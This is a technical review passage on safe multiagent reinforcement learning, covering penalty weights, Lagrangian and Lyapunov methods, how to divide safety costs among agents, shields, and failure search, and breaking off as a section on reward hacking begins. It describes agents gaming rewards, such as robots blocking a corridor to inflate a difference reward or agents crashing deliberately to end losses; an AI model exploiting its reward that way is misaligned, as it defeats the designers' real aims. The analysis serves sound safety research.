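Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) conclude in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that using the constraint's value as the penalty gives only a weak notion of safety. They show that simple changes to the penalty can enforce limits on probabilities instead.

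Let the cost of a run be 1 if the total harm exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. The average of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the threshold, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most one run in a hundred may do so. With a threshold of 50, the cost now distinguishes the scraping agents, which never exceed it, from the disaster-prone agents, which exceed it in 1% of runs.

However, this kind of cost gives the agents less to learn from. It penalizes a run just above the threshold as much as one far above it, and if runs above the threshold are rare, the agents seldom experience the penalty. A designer might therefore train with a graded penalty and use the probability limit to decide how heavily to weight it.

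Tabas and colleagues also examine what the penalty does to the agents' value estimates. For any fixed set of policies,

value with penalty = task value − λ × expected cost

If an agent stores only a combined estimate of reward and penalty, that estimate is out of date whenever the penalty weight λ changes. An agent that estimates the two separately can apply the new weight immediately. Tabas and colleagues show that ignoring this structure affects learning, so adjusting the weight can disturb training in another way that a fixed weight would not.

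### Adjusting the weight within an episode

A Lagrangian method usually changes λ between episodes, so the penalty stays the same however much harm the agents have already done in the current episode. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) compares this with a penalty that changes at every step. The agents are the users and base stations of a simulated mobile network. Each base station has an energy budget, and each user has a budget for handovers, which are switches from one station to another. These budgets limit resources, not physical harm, but handovers do depend on joint actions, because one occurs only if a user requests a new station and that station agrees.

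In the Lagrangian version, each budget has its own weight, which rises after an episode in which the agents overspent. The other version comes from Lyapunov optimisation, a technique from control theory, and keeps a running total of overspending:

next total = max(0, current total + amount spent − allowance per step)

The running total is the penalty weight for the next step and resets to zero at the start of each episode. Both versions use HAPPO, the algorithm that SMALL builds on. In HAPPO, one group of agents updates first, and the other then corrects for the change.

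The two versions have different guarantees. For the Lagrangian version, Jeong and colleagues prove that the expected violation, averaged over K training episodes, is at most proportional to 1/√K. The proof assumes that each policy update comes within a fixed distance of the best possible. Because the bound covers only the average, an episode under budget can offset one over budget, as in the alternating run above. The bound also doesn't restrict when the agents use their budget within an episode, so a base station could use all its energy in the first half and switch off for the rest.

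Jeong and colleagues bound the running total of a station's spending at every point in the episode. The total can exceed the station's proportional share only by an amount that grows with the square root of the time elapsed, so the excess becomes small relative to the share. To prove this, they assume that the agents learn to spend less when the total is high, and they then check that assumption by experiment.

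The running total starts at zero, so the penalty is weak at first. Jeong and colleagues analyse a simple controller that stays on until the penalty outweighs the immediate benefit. If being on uses 1 unit per step, the allowance is 0.5 units per step and the benefit is 10, the total grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 10 after 20 steps. By then the controller has used 20 units against an allowance of 10. A trained agent can do better by learning to hold back early, but only if the penalty is large enough compared with the reward.

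The experiments showed the same trade-off. One version with a running total nearly reached its final performance after one training episode, but it was slow to restrain spending when budgets were tight. Rescaling the penalty substantially narrowed the performance gap between it and the Lagrangian methods, which needed more training. A designer using the running total therefore still has to choose a scale by hand, much as with the fixed penalty that these methods were supposed to replace.

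Once training is over, Jeong and colleagues enforce the budgets with a filter rather than with either kind of weight, because the budgets must hold in every run and a limit on expected cost may allow some runs to exceed them. The filter works like a shield. It forces a station without enough energy to switch off, and it lets a user with no handovers left request only the station that last served it. They turn the filter off during training so that the agents can learn from their violations.

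The filter guarantees that the agents stay within budget whatever they have learned, because each station and each user can do so by its own choice. On the bridge, an agent that waits cannot stop the other two from crossing, so a filter would have to coordinate all three.

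## Which agents should be charged for an unsafe joint action?

A penalty weight determines how much a team loses for causing harm, but the designer must still decide which agents to penalize. After a crash at the junction, a program could penalize the car that should have given way, penalize both cars equally, penalize each car for the difference its own action made, or learn how to divide the penalty. These rules need different information and fail in different ways.

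### Charging the agent at fault

Suppose car 2 has priority, and a program charges only car 1 for a crash, at 7 points. In the equilibrium in which both cars randomise, car 1 still drives on one time in 3. Car 2 now drives on only one time in 10, even though it is not charged, because each car's behaviour in such an equilibrium must leave the other indifferent between its two actions. The cars crash one time in 30, compared with one time in 100 when the program charges both.

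Charging car 1 for driving on without priority, whether or not it crashes, works much better. Driving on earns car 1 at most 1 point more than giving way, so any charge above 1 makes giving way its better choice whatever car 2 does. Car 2 then drives on, and this is the only equilibrium, a result that no crash penalty could achieve. These figures are calculated from the junction's payoffs, not taken from published results.

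This requires a rule for who should give way and a program to detect breaches. Roads have such rules, but many tasks don't. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the example of several robots carrying one rigid load. If the load hits an obstacle, it is hard to tell which robot caused the crash.

A bad rule for assigning penalties teaches the wrong agent to be careful. If the rule always penalizes the rear car in a collision, the front car has less reason to avoid braking sharply, and the rear car may learn to keep an excessive distance.

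### Charging everyone equally

Charging all agents equally requires the least information, since the program only has to detect the harm. The designer can split one penalty among the agents or give each agent the full penalty.

Splitting the penalty among all agents encourages free-riding in large teams. If 100 agents share a penalty of 10, each loses 0.1. An agent that gains 1 from an action that is certain to cause harm still has a net gain of 0.9, although the team has a net loss of 9.

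If every agent receives the full penalty, free-riding no longer helps, but the penalty becomes a noisy signal of each agent's own behavior. Suppose each of 100 agents independently causes harm in a tenth of all steps. The number of harmful events caused by the other 99 typically varies by about 3 from step to step, while one agent's choice changes the total by only 1. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem with team rewards, where hundreds of other agents can drown out one agent's contribution.

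Penalising all agents equally can also cause problems in small teams. In the load-carrying example, one of three robots should push sideways to steer around the obstacle while the other two keep pushing forwards. Zheng and colleagues argue that an equal penalty gives the three robots conflicting corrections, which can leave them deadlocked.

### One limit for the team or one for each agent

Cost limits raise the same question. A team limit of 20 collisions for ten agents could be split into individual limits of 2 each. Individual limits stop one agent from causing all 20 collisions, but they may also hold back an agent that has to work in a crowded place, even if the others have had few collisions.

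*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) compares individual and team limits using a method called E2C. With individual limits, each agent has its own penalty weight and estimates its own costs from local information. A team limit uses one weight and estimates costs from every agent's observations and actions, which usually gives better estimates but scales badly as the team grows.

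E2C also gives agents a bonus for observations that differ from earlier ones in the episode. The bonus counters the freezing problem described earlier. In some of the tests, agents with a cost limit but no such bonus learned to stay still to avoid collisions.

In the main test, six to ten simulated rovers had to gather in groups of three or four to observe points of interest without colliding. Averaged over ten runs, E2C agents earned about as much reward as agents trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm with no safety term, and incurred roughly half the collision cost. As the number of rovers increased, agents under the team limit earned more reward than those under individual limits. In two smaller games with a hostile agent, the kind of limit made no significant difference.

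*Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), the short published version, reports up to 50% fewer unsafe behaviours. The halving in the rover test is relative to agents with no safety term, so it provides little evidence about which agents to charge. The paper's direct comparison of limits is more relevant, and in it the team version did better in one of two tasks.

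### Charging each agent for the difference it makes

A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = G(what happened) − G(the same, but with agent i taking its default action)

Here G is the team's score. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests the equivalent for safety costs, charging each agent for the marginal increase in global risk it causes.

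On the bridge, let the team score 1 for each agent that crosses and lose Λ if the bridge fails, and let waiting be the default action. When all three agents cross, the score is 3 − Λ. If one of them had waited, the bridge would still have failed, and the score would have been 2 − Λ. Each agent's difference reward is therefore

(3 − Λ) − (2 − Λ) = +1

Nobody pays for the failure. If the team instead loses Λ for each agent above one, the difference reward becomes

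(3 − 2Λ) − (2 − Λ) = 1 − Λ

Now each agent does better by waiting when Λ exceeds 1. The table compares the charging rules for the case where the other two agents cross. Like the calculations above, it is arithmetic and not a published result.

| Rule | Reward for crossing | Reward for waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Split Λ among agents on the bridge** | 1 − Λ/3 | 0 | Λ > 3 |
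| **Split Λ among all three agents** | 1 − Λ/3 | −Λ/3 | never |
| **Difference reward, one penalty for failure** | 1 | 0 | never |
| **Difference reward, Λ per agent above one** | 1 − Λ | 0 | Λ > 1 |

The penalties from difference rewards also may not add up to the harm. If only two agents cross and the bridge fails, withdrawing either one would have saved it. Each agent then receives the full penalty Λ, although the team lost Λ only once.

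*A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) proves that in any given state, with the other agents' actions held fixed, a difference reward ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team's score, because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does. In a one-step game, difference rewards therefore have the same equilibria as giving every agent the whole team score. They help learning by removing much of the noise from the other agents, but they cannot fix a penalty that stays the same when one agent withdraws.

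### The default action

By the same argument, the default action does not affect which action is best in a one-step game, but it does affect which agents appear to be penalized. At the junction, the cars' combined score is 0 for a crash and 9 if one gives way. If the default is giving way, each car in a crash gets a difference reward of −9. If the default is driving on, each car in a crash gets 0, and a car that gives way to another gets +9. The incentive is the same, but a designer who sees rewards of 0 in the logs might conclude that neither car was responsible for the crash.

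The problem becomes more serious over several steps. Suppose either of two robots can put out a fire, which is worth 5 to the team. If both are in position, robot 1 gets a difference reward of 0 for putting it out, because robot 2 would have done so anyway. If robot 1 first blocks the corridor so that robot 2 can't get there, its difference reward rises to 5, although the team has gained nothing. Mannion and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares actions within one state, and here an earlier action changed the other robot's state. Devlin and colleagues also warn that difference rewards must alter the Nash equilibria in some problems, because these rewards are not potential-based.

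The program also needs the team's score for a joint action the agents didn't take. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) calculate this score directly when they know the reward function, and otherwise train a neural network to estimate it. For safety, the network has to estimate the score for accidents accurately, but accidents may be rare in its training data.

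### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. One, called CaP, pays each agent the full team score and uses the score without that agent as the potential:

shaped reward = G + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) = G(s without agent i)

This is potential-based, so it preserves the equilibria of the team score, and the designer doesn't have to write a potential function by hand. The other combination, DRiP, adds a designer-written potential to the difference reward. It preserves the equilibria of the difference reward, which may differ from those of the team score.

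In one test, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each with room for seven. Agents using DRiP settled 23.8 times faster than agents using difference rewards alone. In another, four agents explored a large grid, and DRiP raised the team's score by 196%. However, the potential for the beach assigned each agent a preferred section, which nearly specified the solution. A misleading potential lowered the final score.

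The early results on difference rewards are now mainly of historical interest because they came from simple Q-learning on tasks without a safety cost. In 2017, Mannion and colleagues tested 100 agents on a beach task with two competing goals. Across 50 runs, agents trained on difference rewards found 16 of the 19 best possible trade-offs, while agents trained on the team's score or their own local reward found none. Castellini and colleagues, among others, later applied difference rewards to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agents' policies directly.

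Devlin and colleagues also note that difference rewards work best when the team's score changes gradually, as it does when each extra agent on the bridge adds a penalty.

### Charging pairs of agents

Many dangers, such as collisions, mainly involve two agents. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assign collision costs to pairs. For each pair, a neural network estimates the future task reward and the future collision cost separately. The task reward is the sum of the two agents' difference rewards, and the cost counts only collisions between those two. All pairs share one network, so larger teams don't need more.

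Before acting, the agents exchange messages to look for the joint action with the highest total over all pairs of

task value − λ × expected collision cost

The weight λ enters only at this point, so the designer can change it after training.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested teams of 3 to 10 agents that had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. With three agents and moderate weights, the team covered 70–82% of the landmarks at 93–99% safety. They report that, for any given level of safety, their method's best settings covered at least as many landmarks as any of five other methods. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they could test many weights on one trained model, while the other methods needed a new model trained for each setting. With 10 agents, MAPPO had comparable coverage at some settings, though its results varied more. Weights of 5 or more made the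 agents move erratically, which could cause new collisions.

The convergence theory assumes that each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, so one agent cannot push another. It also relies on a zero duality gap, which is not guaranteed when agents randomise separately.

Charging Λ for each pair of crossing agents would work well on the bridge. Three crossing agents form three pairs, and if one withdraws, only one pair is left. Each agent's difference reward is therefore (3 − 3Λ) − (2 − Λ) = 1 − 2Λ, so each agent does better by withdrawing once Λ exceeds 1/2. But if the bridge could hold two agents and failed only with three, no sum of costs over pairs could describe the danger exactly, because it would either charge two agents for crossing safely or miss the failure with three.

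### Dividing a cost by each agent's influence

SafeDiSTL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, can handle a danger that involves the whole team. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, and the cost of a run is its worst violation. At each step:

1. The program adds a cost only if the violation is worse than any earlier one in the run.
2. It uses a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the rest of the run, to measure each agent's influence on the safety score.
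3. It divides the added cost in proportion to that influence.

With N agents, agent i's charge at step t is

charge = N × added cost × (influence of agent i / total influence of all agents)

Suppose three robots carry a load, the violation grows by 0.2, and their influences are 3, 1 and 1. The method charges them 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12. The average charge is still 0.2, so the method changes only how the charge is split among the robots. The penalty weight still responds to the undivided cost.

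Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times on three tasks. In the transport task, three robots pushed a package to a goal, and a run counted as a safe success if the package arrived without touching an obstacle. The table also shows the best of four versions that charged all the robots equally.

| Obstacles | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Best equal-charge version | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
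| **1** | 8.8% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| **2** | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| **3** | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 3.5% |

Dividing the cost clearly helped with one or two obstacles. With three, SafeDiSTL kept the package clear of obstacles in only 17% of runs. The best equal-charge version did so in 71%, but it very rarely reached the goal.

In the navigation task, four agents had to stay within communication range while passing through gaps. SafeDiSTL had a safe-success rate of 43.9%, against 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 12.0% for the best equal-charge version.

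The result was different in the traffic task, where six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a city centre that became congested above a certain number. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO with no limit, and spent 0.3% as much time above the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO completed only 42–48% as many trips as MAPPO. But one version of SafeDiSTL that charged all agents equally completed 79% as many, with 0.5% as much time above the limit. SafeDiSTL's advantage over the older algorithms in this task therefore seems to come from other parts of the method, such as charging only for a new worst violation.

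SafeDiSTL also measures how strongly an action affects safety, but not whether it helps or harms. A robot that pushes hard to steer the load away from an obstacle could therefore be penalized more than the robots pushing towards it. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also list the need for a differentiable simulator, although the influences could be estimated from repeated simulations instead.

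### Learning who should pay

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, ask which division of the penalty leaves the team best off. They imagine two delivery robots meeting in a narrow corridor, one with an urgent package. Either can give way safely, but the team loses less if the other robot does. Their method, LiRA, learns a share ρᵢ for each agent, with the shares adding up to 1, and trains agent i on

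shaped rᵢ = rᵢ − Nλρᵢc

With equal shares, this is the ordinary Lagrangian penalty. To choose the shares, the program copies the agents partway through training, trains the copies for a few updates, and measures their total task reward. It uses the results to adjust the shares, then discards the copies.

Giving each agent its own penalty weight does not necessarily mean that agents are charged different amounts. When Cao and colleagues tried this with three buildings sharing an electricity limit, the weights stayed equal because they started equal and responded to the same total cost. LiRA gave shares of about 0.39 each to two buildings that were cooling too much and 0.22 to one that was already too warm. In the run they examined closely, the first two buildings cooled less, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable.

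The safety evidence comes from a driving simulator with four cars and a limit of 1 safety event per thousand steps. Over six training runs, LiRA averaged 0.89 events, equal shares 1.02 and separate weights 1.34. LiRA also earned 29% more task reward than equal shares. The safety gap between LiRA and equal shares is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.4 for LiRA. In an inventory task with 400 agents, LiRA reduced one of two shared costs slightly, but that cost still exceeded its limit.

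Learning the shares adds settings that the designer has to tune. Cao and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings in the building task, and three of them earned less reward than equal shares did. Only the combination used for the main result kept the average cost within the limit. The shares are also the same in every state, so LiRA cannot charge one car more at a junction where it lacks priority and the other car more at the next.

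## How often do agents trained with safety penalties still behave unsafely?

Agents trained with a collision penalty usually still collide, but the published rates vary widely. On one small map, two agents had no collisions in 100 test episodes. In a task with four agents and four obstacles, agents got through fewer than half of the episodes safely. These experiments used different tasks, algorithms and penalties, so studies that tested penalties and other methods on the same task are more informative.

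### Penalties compared with cost limits

Du and colleagues argue that reward shaping alone does not keep agents safe. They placed 3, 6 or 9 agents in a simulated arena with an equal number of obstacles, and counted collisions while each agent tried to reach its own goal. They compared four methods:

- **RMAPPO**, a version of MAPPO with memory, penalises collisions.
- **InforMARL** also penalises collisions, and its agents share information through a graph neural network, which passes messages between nearby agents.
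- **RMACPO**, a version of MACPO with memory, limits each agent to an expected cost of one collision per episode.
- **SS-MARL**, their own method, combines the same limit with a graph neural network.

The table shows the average number of collisions over 100 test episodes. The figures in brackets are the percentage of episodes in which every agent reached its goal. The RMACPO and SS-MARL results are for the versions in which all agents share one policy network.

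| Method | Safety term | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RMAPPO** | Penalty | 10.42 (96%) | 13.87 (6%) | 38.06 (0%) |
| **InforMARL** | Penalty | 3.93 (98%) | 11.65 (52%) | 14.03 (0%) |
| **RMACPO** | Limit | 7.72 (87%) | 23.52 (0%) | 38.20 (0%) |
| **SS-MARL** | Limit | 2.06 (100%) | 4.11 (93%) | 7.00 (3%) |

The collision figures appear to be totals for the whole team, since Du and colleagues treat a cost of 7 for nine agents as within the limit of one per agent. On that reading, only SS-MARL met the limit. InforMARL's agents collided two to three times as often.

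However, the limit alone cannot explain SS-MARL's advantage, because RMACPO had the same limit and exceeded it at every team size. RMAPPO and RMACPO make the closest comparison, since both have memory and receive information about the whole arena. RMACPO had fewer collisions than RMAPPO with three agents, more with six and about the same number with nine. When each of the nine agents had its own network, RMACPO had about 20 collisions, roughly half as many as RMAPPO. InforMARL, which uses a penalty, did better than both. The way agents process and share information therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between a penalty and a limit.

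The policy network also affects how often agents collide. When each of three SS-MARL agents had its own network, the team averaged 3.90 collisions, almost exactly as many as InforMARL.

Du and colleagues set the collision penalty to half the reward for reaching a goal. They say that larger penalties kept rewards from converging without making the agents safer, which fits the earlier evidence on large penalties. But they give collision figures for only one penalty size, so the table doesn't show how much safer each penalty method could have made the agents by giving up some task reward.

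### More agents than in training

Du and colleagues also trained agents in groups of three and then tested them in groups of up to 96, without further training. They extended the episodes to 200 steps because agents had further to travel in the larger arenas. With 96 SS-MARL agents, the whole group reached its goals in more than 90% of tests, with fewer than five collisions per agent. InforMARL did worse on both measures.

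This is a surprisingly good result, given that SS-MARL agents trained in a group of nine all reached their goals in only 3% of tests. The longer episodes probably explain some of the difference, but good habits may also be easier to learn in a small group. The collision limit gives no guarantee for the larger groups, because it applied only to the situations that three agents encountered in training.

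The policies also worked in two trials with small wheeled robots, one with three robots and one with six. Neither trial had a collision, but two trials are too few to reliably estimate how often collisions would happen.

### Why the first violations happen anyway

All these figures describe agents after training. During training, agents learn from a crash penalty only after they crash, so the penalty cannot prevent the first crash.

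Suppose an independent learner at the junction estimates that driving on is worth 5 and giving way is worth 4. After each attempt, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. With a penalty of 7, its first crash lowers the estimate for driving on to

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−7) = 3.8

The car now chooses to give way. Without the penalty, a crash gives a reward of 0, and the car would need three crashes in a row before it switched to giving way. A larger penalty can therefore reduce the number of crashes needed for learning, but not to zero. In a complex environment, agents may also have to learn this separately for many situations.

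A graded penalty helps because agents are penalized for coming close to each other, not only for crashing. But learning agents sometimes try random actions, which can cause crashes even after the agents have learned how to avoid them. Suppose two cars have learned that car 1 gives way and car 2 drives on, but each picks one of these two actions at random 5% of the time. Car 1 then drives on 2.5% of the time and car 2 drives on 97.5% of the time. They crash when both drive on, which happens about once in 41 meetings, however large the penalty is.

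### Shields built from a model

Preventing the first crash requires some knowledge of danger before training starts. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put this knowledge into a shield for the whole team:

1. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic and supplies a rough model of how joint actions affect safety. For collisions, the model might cover only the distance between agents.
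2. A program treats the problem as a game between the shield and the environment. It finds every situation from which the shield can keep the agents safe for ever.
3. At each step, the shield allows the agents' joint action if it leads to one of these situations. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible.
4. Any agent whose action the shield changed loses a fixed amount of reward.

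For example, suppose one agent stays in cell 3 of a corridor while its neighbour tries to move in from cell 4. The shield keeps the neighbour in cell 4 and subtracts 1 from its reward. The neighbour learns from the penalty, without crashing, that the move was bad.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this with two agents crossing four small maps. Each agent earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for colliding with the other agent. Some pairs were independent Q-learners, while others used CQ-learning, in which agents mostly act independently but take each other into account where conflicts occur.

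The table shows collisions in testing, with the average number of steps per episode in brackets. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Map | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ-learning with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISR** | 20.3 (30.4) | 0.4 (8.7) | 0 (7.0) |
| **Pentagon** | 11.6 (46.6) | 0.2 (11.0) | 0 (12.1) |
| **MIT** | 0 (20.8) | 0.9 (42.9) | 0 (28.4) |
| **SUNY** | 72.6 (34.8) | 0.3 (14.0) | 0 (12.0) |

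The collision counts are probably totals over the ten test episodes in each run. If agents on the SUNY map had collided 72.6 times in a single episode, they would have lost more than 2,000 points, but their average reward was about −160.

The shield prevented every collision, and on three of the maps it also helped agents reach their targets in fewer steps. But on the MIT map, independent learners with only a penalty also had no collisions and were faster than the shielded agents.

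The test conditions also favoured the shield. Agents still explored 5% of the time during testing, and a shield blocks dangerous random moves as well as dangerous choices. Some of the few collisions under plain CQ-learning may therefore have come from random moves, in which case the learned policies were safer than they appear in the table.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also varied the collision penalty. With independent Q-learning, larger penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and agents took longer to reach their targets. On two maps, they stopped pursuing the targets altogether. Penalties were much more effective with CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account. A fairly small penalty quickly reduced collisions, though not always to zero.

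### Dividing the shield into smaller ones

The work needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on these maps.

Their alternative, a factored shield, divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield, which monitors only the agents inside. An agent can cross into another block only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise it stays put, which can cause delays, and each shield accounts for the possibility that an agent due to leave will remain. On the four maps, factored shields also prevented every collision, but agents needed slightly more steps than with a central shield.

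Factored shields also made it possible to test four agents, this time trained with MADDPG, an algorithm in which agents train together but act separately. The agents had to pass each other on the way to their targets and lost 1 point for a collision. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and about 14,400 times in the other, where they started opposite one another. Shielded agents had no collisions in either layout, even at the start of training, but they earned less reward in the second.

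These guarantees depend on the designer's model. If the model leaves out something important, such as a slippery floor, the shield could allow an action that causes a crash. The designer also has to choose how to divide the map.

### Checking whether the agents can still stop

In *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019), a program checks the agents' chosen actions at each step, so all the safe situations don't have to be worked out in advance. The program predicts where the actions would take the agents, then simulates all of them braking from there. If they could all stop safely, the actions go ahead. Otherwise, any agent in danger starts braking immediately.

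The program then has to check again, because an agent that brakes may end up in another's way. In one example, a robot brakes to avoid an obstacle, which forces the robot beside it to brake as well, while a third can carry on. If the program can't find a safe combination like this, every agent brakes. (Xu and colleagues used a similar braking prediction to calculate the penalty described earlier.)

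Zhang and colleagues prove that agents will always stay safe if they start in a state from which they can stop safely, because they can still brake at every step. The proof assumes that the program has the position of every agent and obstacle and can predict exactly how the agents will move.

Zhang and colleagues tested the shield on teams of three or four agents that had already trained with MADDPG and a collision penalty, using three or four obstacles. Across 500 episodes with four agents and four obstacles, unshielded agents stayed safe for the whole episode less than half the time. Shielded agents were always safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unshielded agents failed because there were too many possible arrangements of agents and obstacles for the neural network to learn to handle them all.

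The shield had little effect on how often three agents reached their goals, but four agents reached theirs much less often with it, probably because they had to brake for each other more. A simpler shield that made every agent brake whenever any agent was in danger did far worse, often by a factor of about ten. The comparison slightly favors unshielded agents, because an agent that collided on the way still counted as reaching its goal.

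This shield operates only after training. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2025) also use predictions to block collisions, but they do so during training as well. They report that their robots, which move as a group towards a single target, had no collisions in simulation or in real-world tests, and that training converged faster with the filter. They also found the robots safe to deploy early in training, when they would have learned very little from a penalty.

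Shields that check agents only in pairs face the three-agent conflict described at the start. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, a shield of this kind keeps two cooperating agents apart but fails when a third joins them.

### Shields learned from collisions

In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) train a shield from experience, for cases where the designer may have neither a model nor a written safety rule. After each step, the agents receive a signal indicating whether their joint action was unsafe. Each agent's network learns from this signal to score each of the agent's own actions between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose only actions that score above 0.5.

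The difficulty is that each agent has to choose from its own list, without knowing what the others will choose. Melcer and colleagues therefore estimate the safety of a joint action as

joint safety = max(D, lowest individual score)

where D is a separate learned value for that joint action. If the network correctly learns that a joint action is unsafe, its joint safety must be close to 0. At least one agent's individual score must then be close to 0 too, so that agent can't take its part in the unsafe combination.

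At the junction, the network learns from the crash that "both drive on" is unsafe, so the learned shield must bar at least one car from driving on. Suppose it bars car 1. "Car 1 drives on, car 2 gives way" is also safe, and D allows the network to record this, but car 1 still can't drive on. The shield in effect gives car 2 priority, which prevents crashes but rules out one safe outcome. The network's design also ensures that every agent always has at least one permitted action.

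Melcer and colleagues compared the shield with ordinary MAPPO and with MAPPO plus a large penalty for unsafe actions, using ten runs of each. In a grid world, agents lost a little reward on every step, and a crash ended the episode. Agents first learned to crash immediately to stop losing reward, despite the large penalty for crashing. The shield soon prevented this, whereas agents without it had to find a better strategy by chance.

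In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained only on the task reward, which had no penalty for bumping into the other cook, kept colliding late into training. Agents trained with an added collision penalty failed to learn a useful policy, and Melcer and colleagues describe them as "afraid" to move. With the learned shield, unsafe actions fell to zero, and the agents earned nearly as much reward as those trained only on the task reward.

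Learned shields, however, share a weakness with penalties, because the network has to be trained on collisions before it can prevent them. The method also assumes that every agent can observe the full state and that a safe joint action always exists. The second assumption fails for a car already travelling too fast to stop. Melcer and colleagues suggest treating any action that leads to such a situation as unsafe, but leave this to future work.

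### Searching for failures

Agents with a low average collision rate may still fail every time in certain situations. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for these situations. Their program varies the starting conditions, such as the agents' speeds and positions, and uses the results of each test to choose the next one.

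A search for failures in policies trained only to maximise task reward found 437 in three tasks: two walking robots carrying a package, three cars driving in a line, and a four-legged robot with each leg controlled by a separate agent.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues then retrained the agents on these failures, using a penalty that grows with the size of the violation and with time. The agents learn to take a safe route to the goal if one exists and otherwise to stay somewhere safe. In that case, the walking robots stand still and balance the package. The retraining corrected all but 10 of the failures, and those 10 began in situations where a violation was already unavoidable. A new search for failures in the retrained walking robots found none.

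Deliberate interference can also make trained agents unsafe, and ordinary tests can miss this risk. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that small changes to some agents' observations can make trained teams much less safe while leaving their task reward largely intact.

### Were the penalties tested fairly?

In all of these comparisons, the researchers who tested the penalty were proposing a different method, so they had less reason to look hard for the best penalty. Their results may still be correct.

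Gangopadhyay and colleagues provide the clearest example. They compared their retraining method with a new MAPPO policy that also had a penalty for violations. The new policy corrected the smallest share of failures and took the longest to train, but its penalty had no adjustable weight. Gangopadhyay and colleagues themselves blame the missing weight for the poor result. Their own theory says that the weight β should satisfy

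β × (size of violation + time step) > reward for that step

For example, if a violation of size 1 earns a reward of 2 at step 9, β must be above 0.2. The retraining method had a large enough weight and the baseline did not, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a well-chosen penalty could achieve. Because the retraining method depends on penalties, its success suggests that they can work well when the weight is suitable and training concentrates on known failures.

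The other comparisons also leave room for doubt. Melcer and colleagues report results for only one size of added penalty, which they call large, and did not search systematically for the best training settings for any method. A smaller penalty might have let the cooks learn. Zhang and colleagues list many of their training settings but not the weight on the collision penalty. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested a range of penalties, so their evidence against relying on penalties is stronger, although the random moves during testing make it hard to avoid every collision without a shield.

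Many tests of safe methods, including the main tests of E2C and SMALL, have no penalty baseline, so it is unclear whether a simple penalty would have worked as well.

In a few cases, penalties match or beat methods with cost limits. InforMARL had fewer collisions than RMACPO at every team size, and RMAPPO had fewer than RMACPO with six agents. In the package-pushing task, MAPPO had a slightly higher safe-success rate than MAPPO-Lagrangian when there was one obstacle. These results show that a method with a cost limit isn't always safer than one with a penalty. They don't establish that penalties are generally as good, because the methods often differed in other ways or did badly overall.

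A fairer test would give both methods the same network and information, try several penalties and limits, and compare task success at equal collision rates. The comparison by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, described earlier, came close to this.

Def-MARL, the method in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), manages the trade-off between safety and the task with an upper bound on the task cost, z, instead of a penalty weight. The task cost could be, for example, the time agents take to reach their goals. The agents train together on policies that take z as an input. When they act, each agent looks for the smallest z that it expects to be safe, using an estimate based on its own observations.

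Suppose a car could cross the junction in 5 seconds by driving straight through, or in 8 seconds by waiting for another car. If the car estimates that any z below 8 would be unsafe, it chooses 8 and waits. When the road is clear, it can choose 5. The designer doesn't have to set a crash penalty in seconds, but the car's safety now depends on how accurate its estimate is.

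## How do agents exploit a shaped reward?

Agents learn from the reward as written, so they can exploit any gap between it and what the designer wanted. Reward hacking means earning a high score on the written reward while failing at the designer's real aim. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when this is possible. A written reward and a true one are "hackable" if there are two policies, A and B, such that

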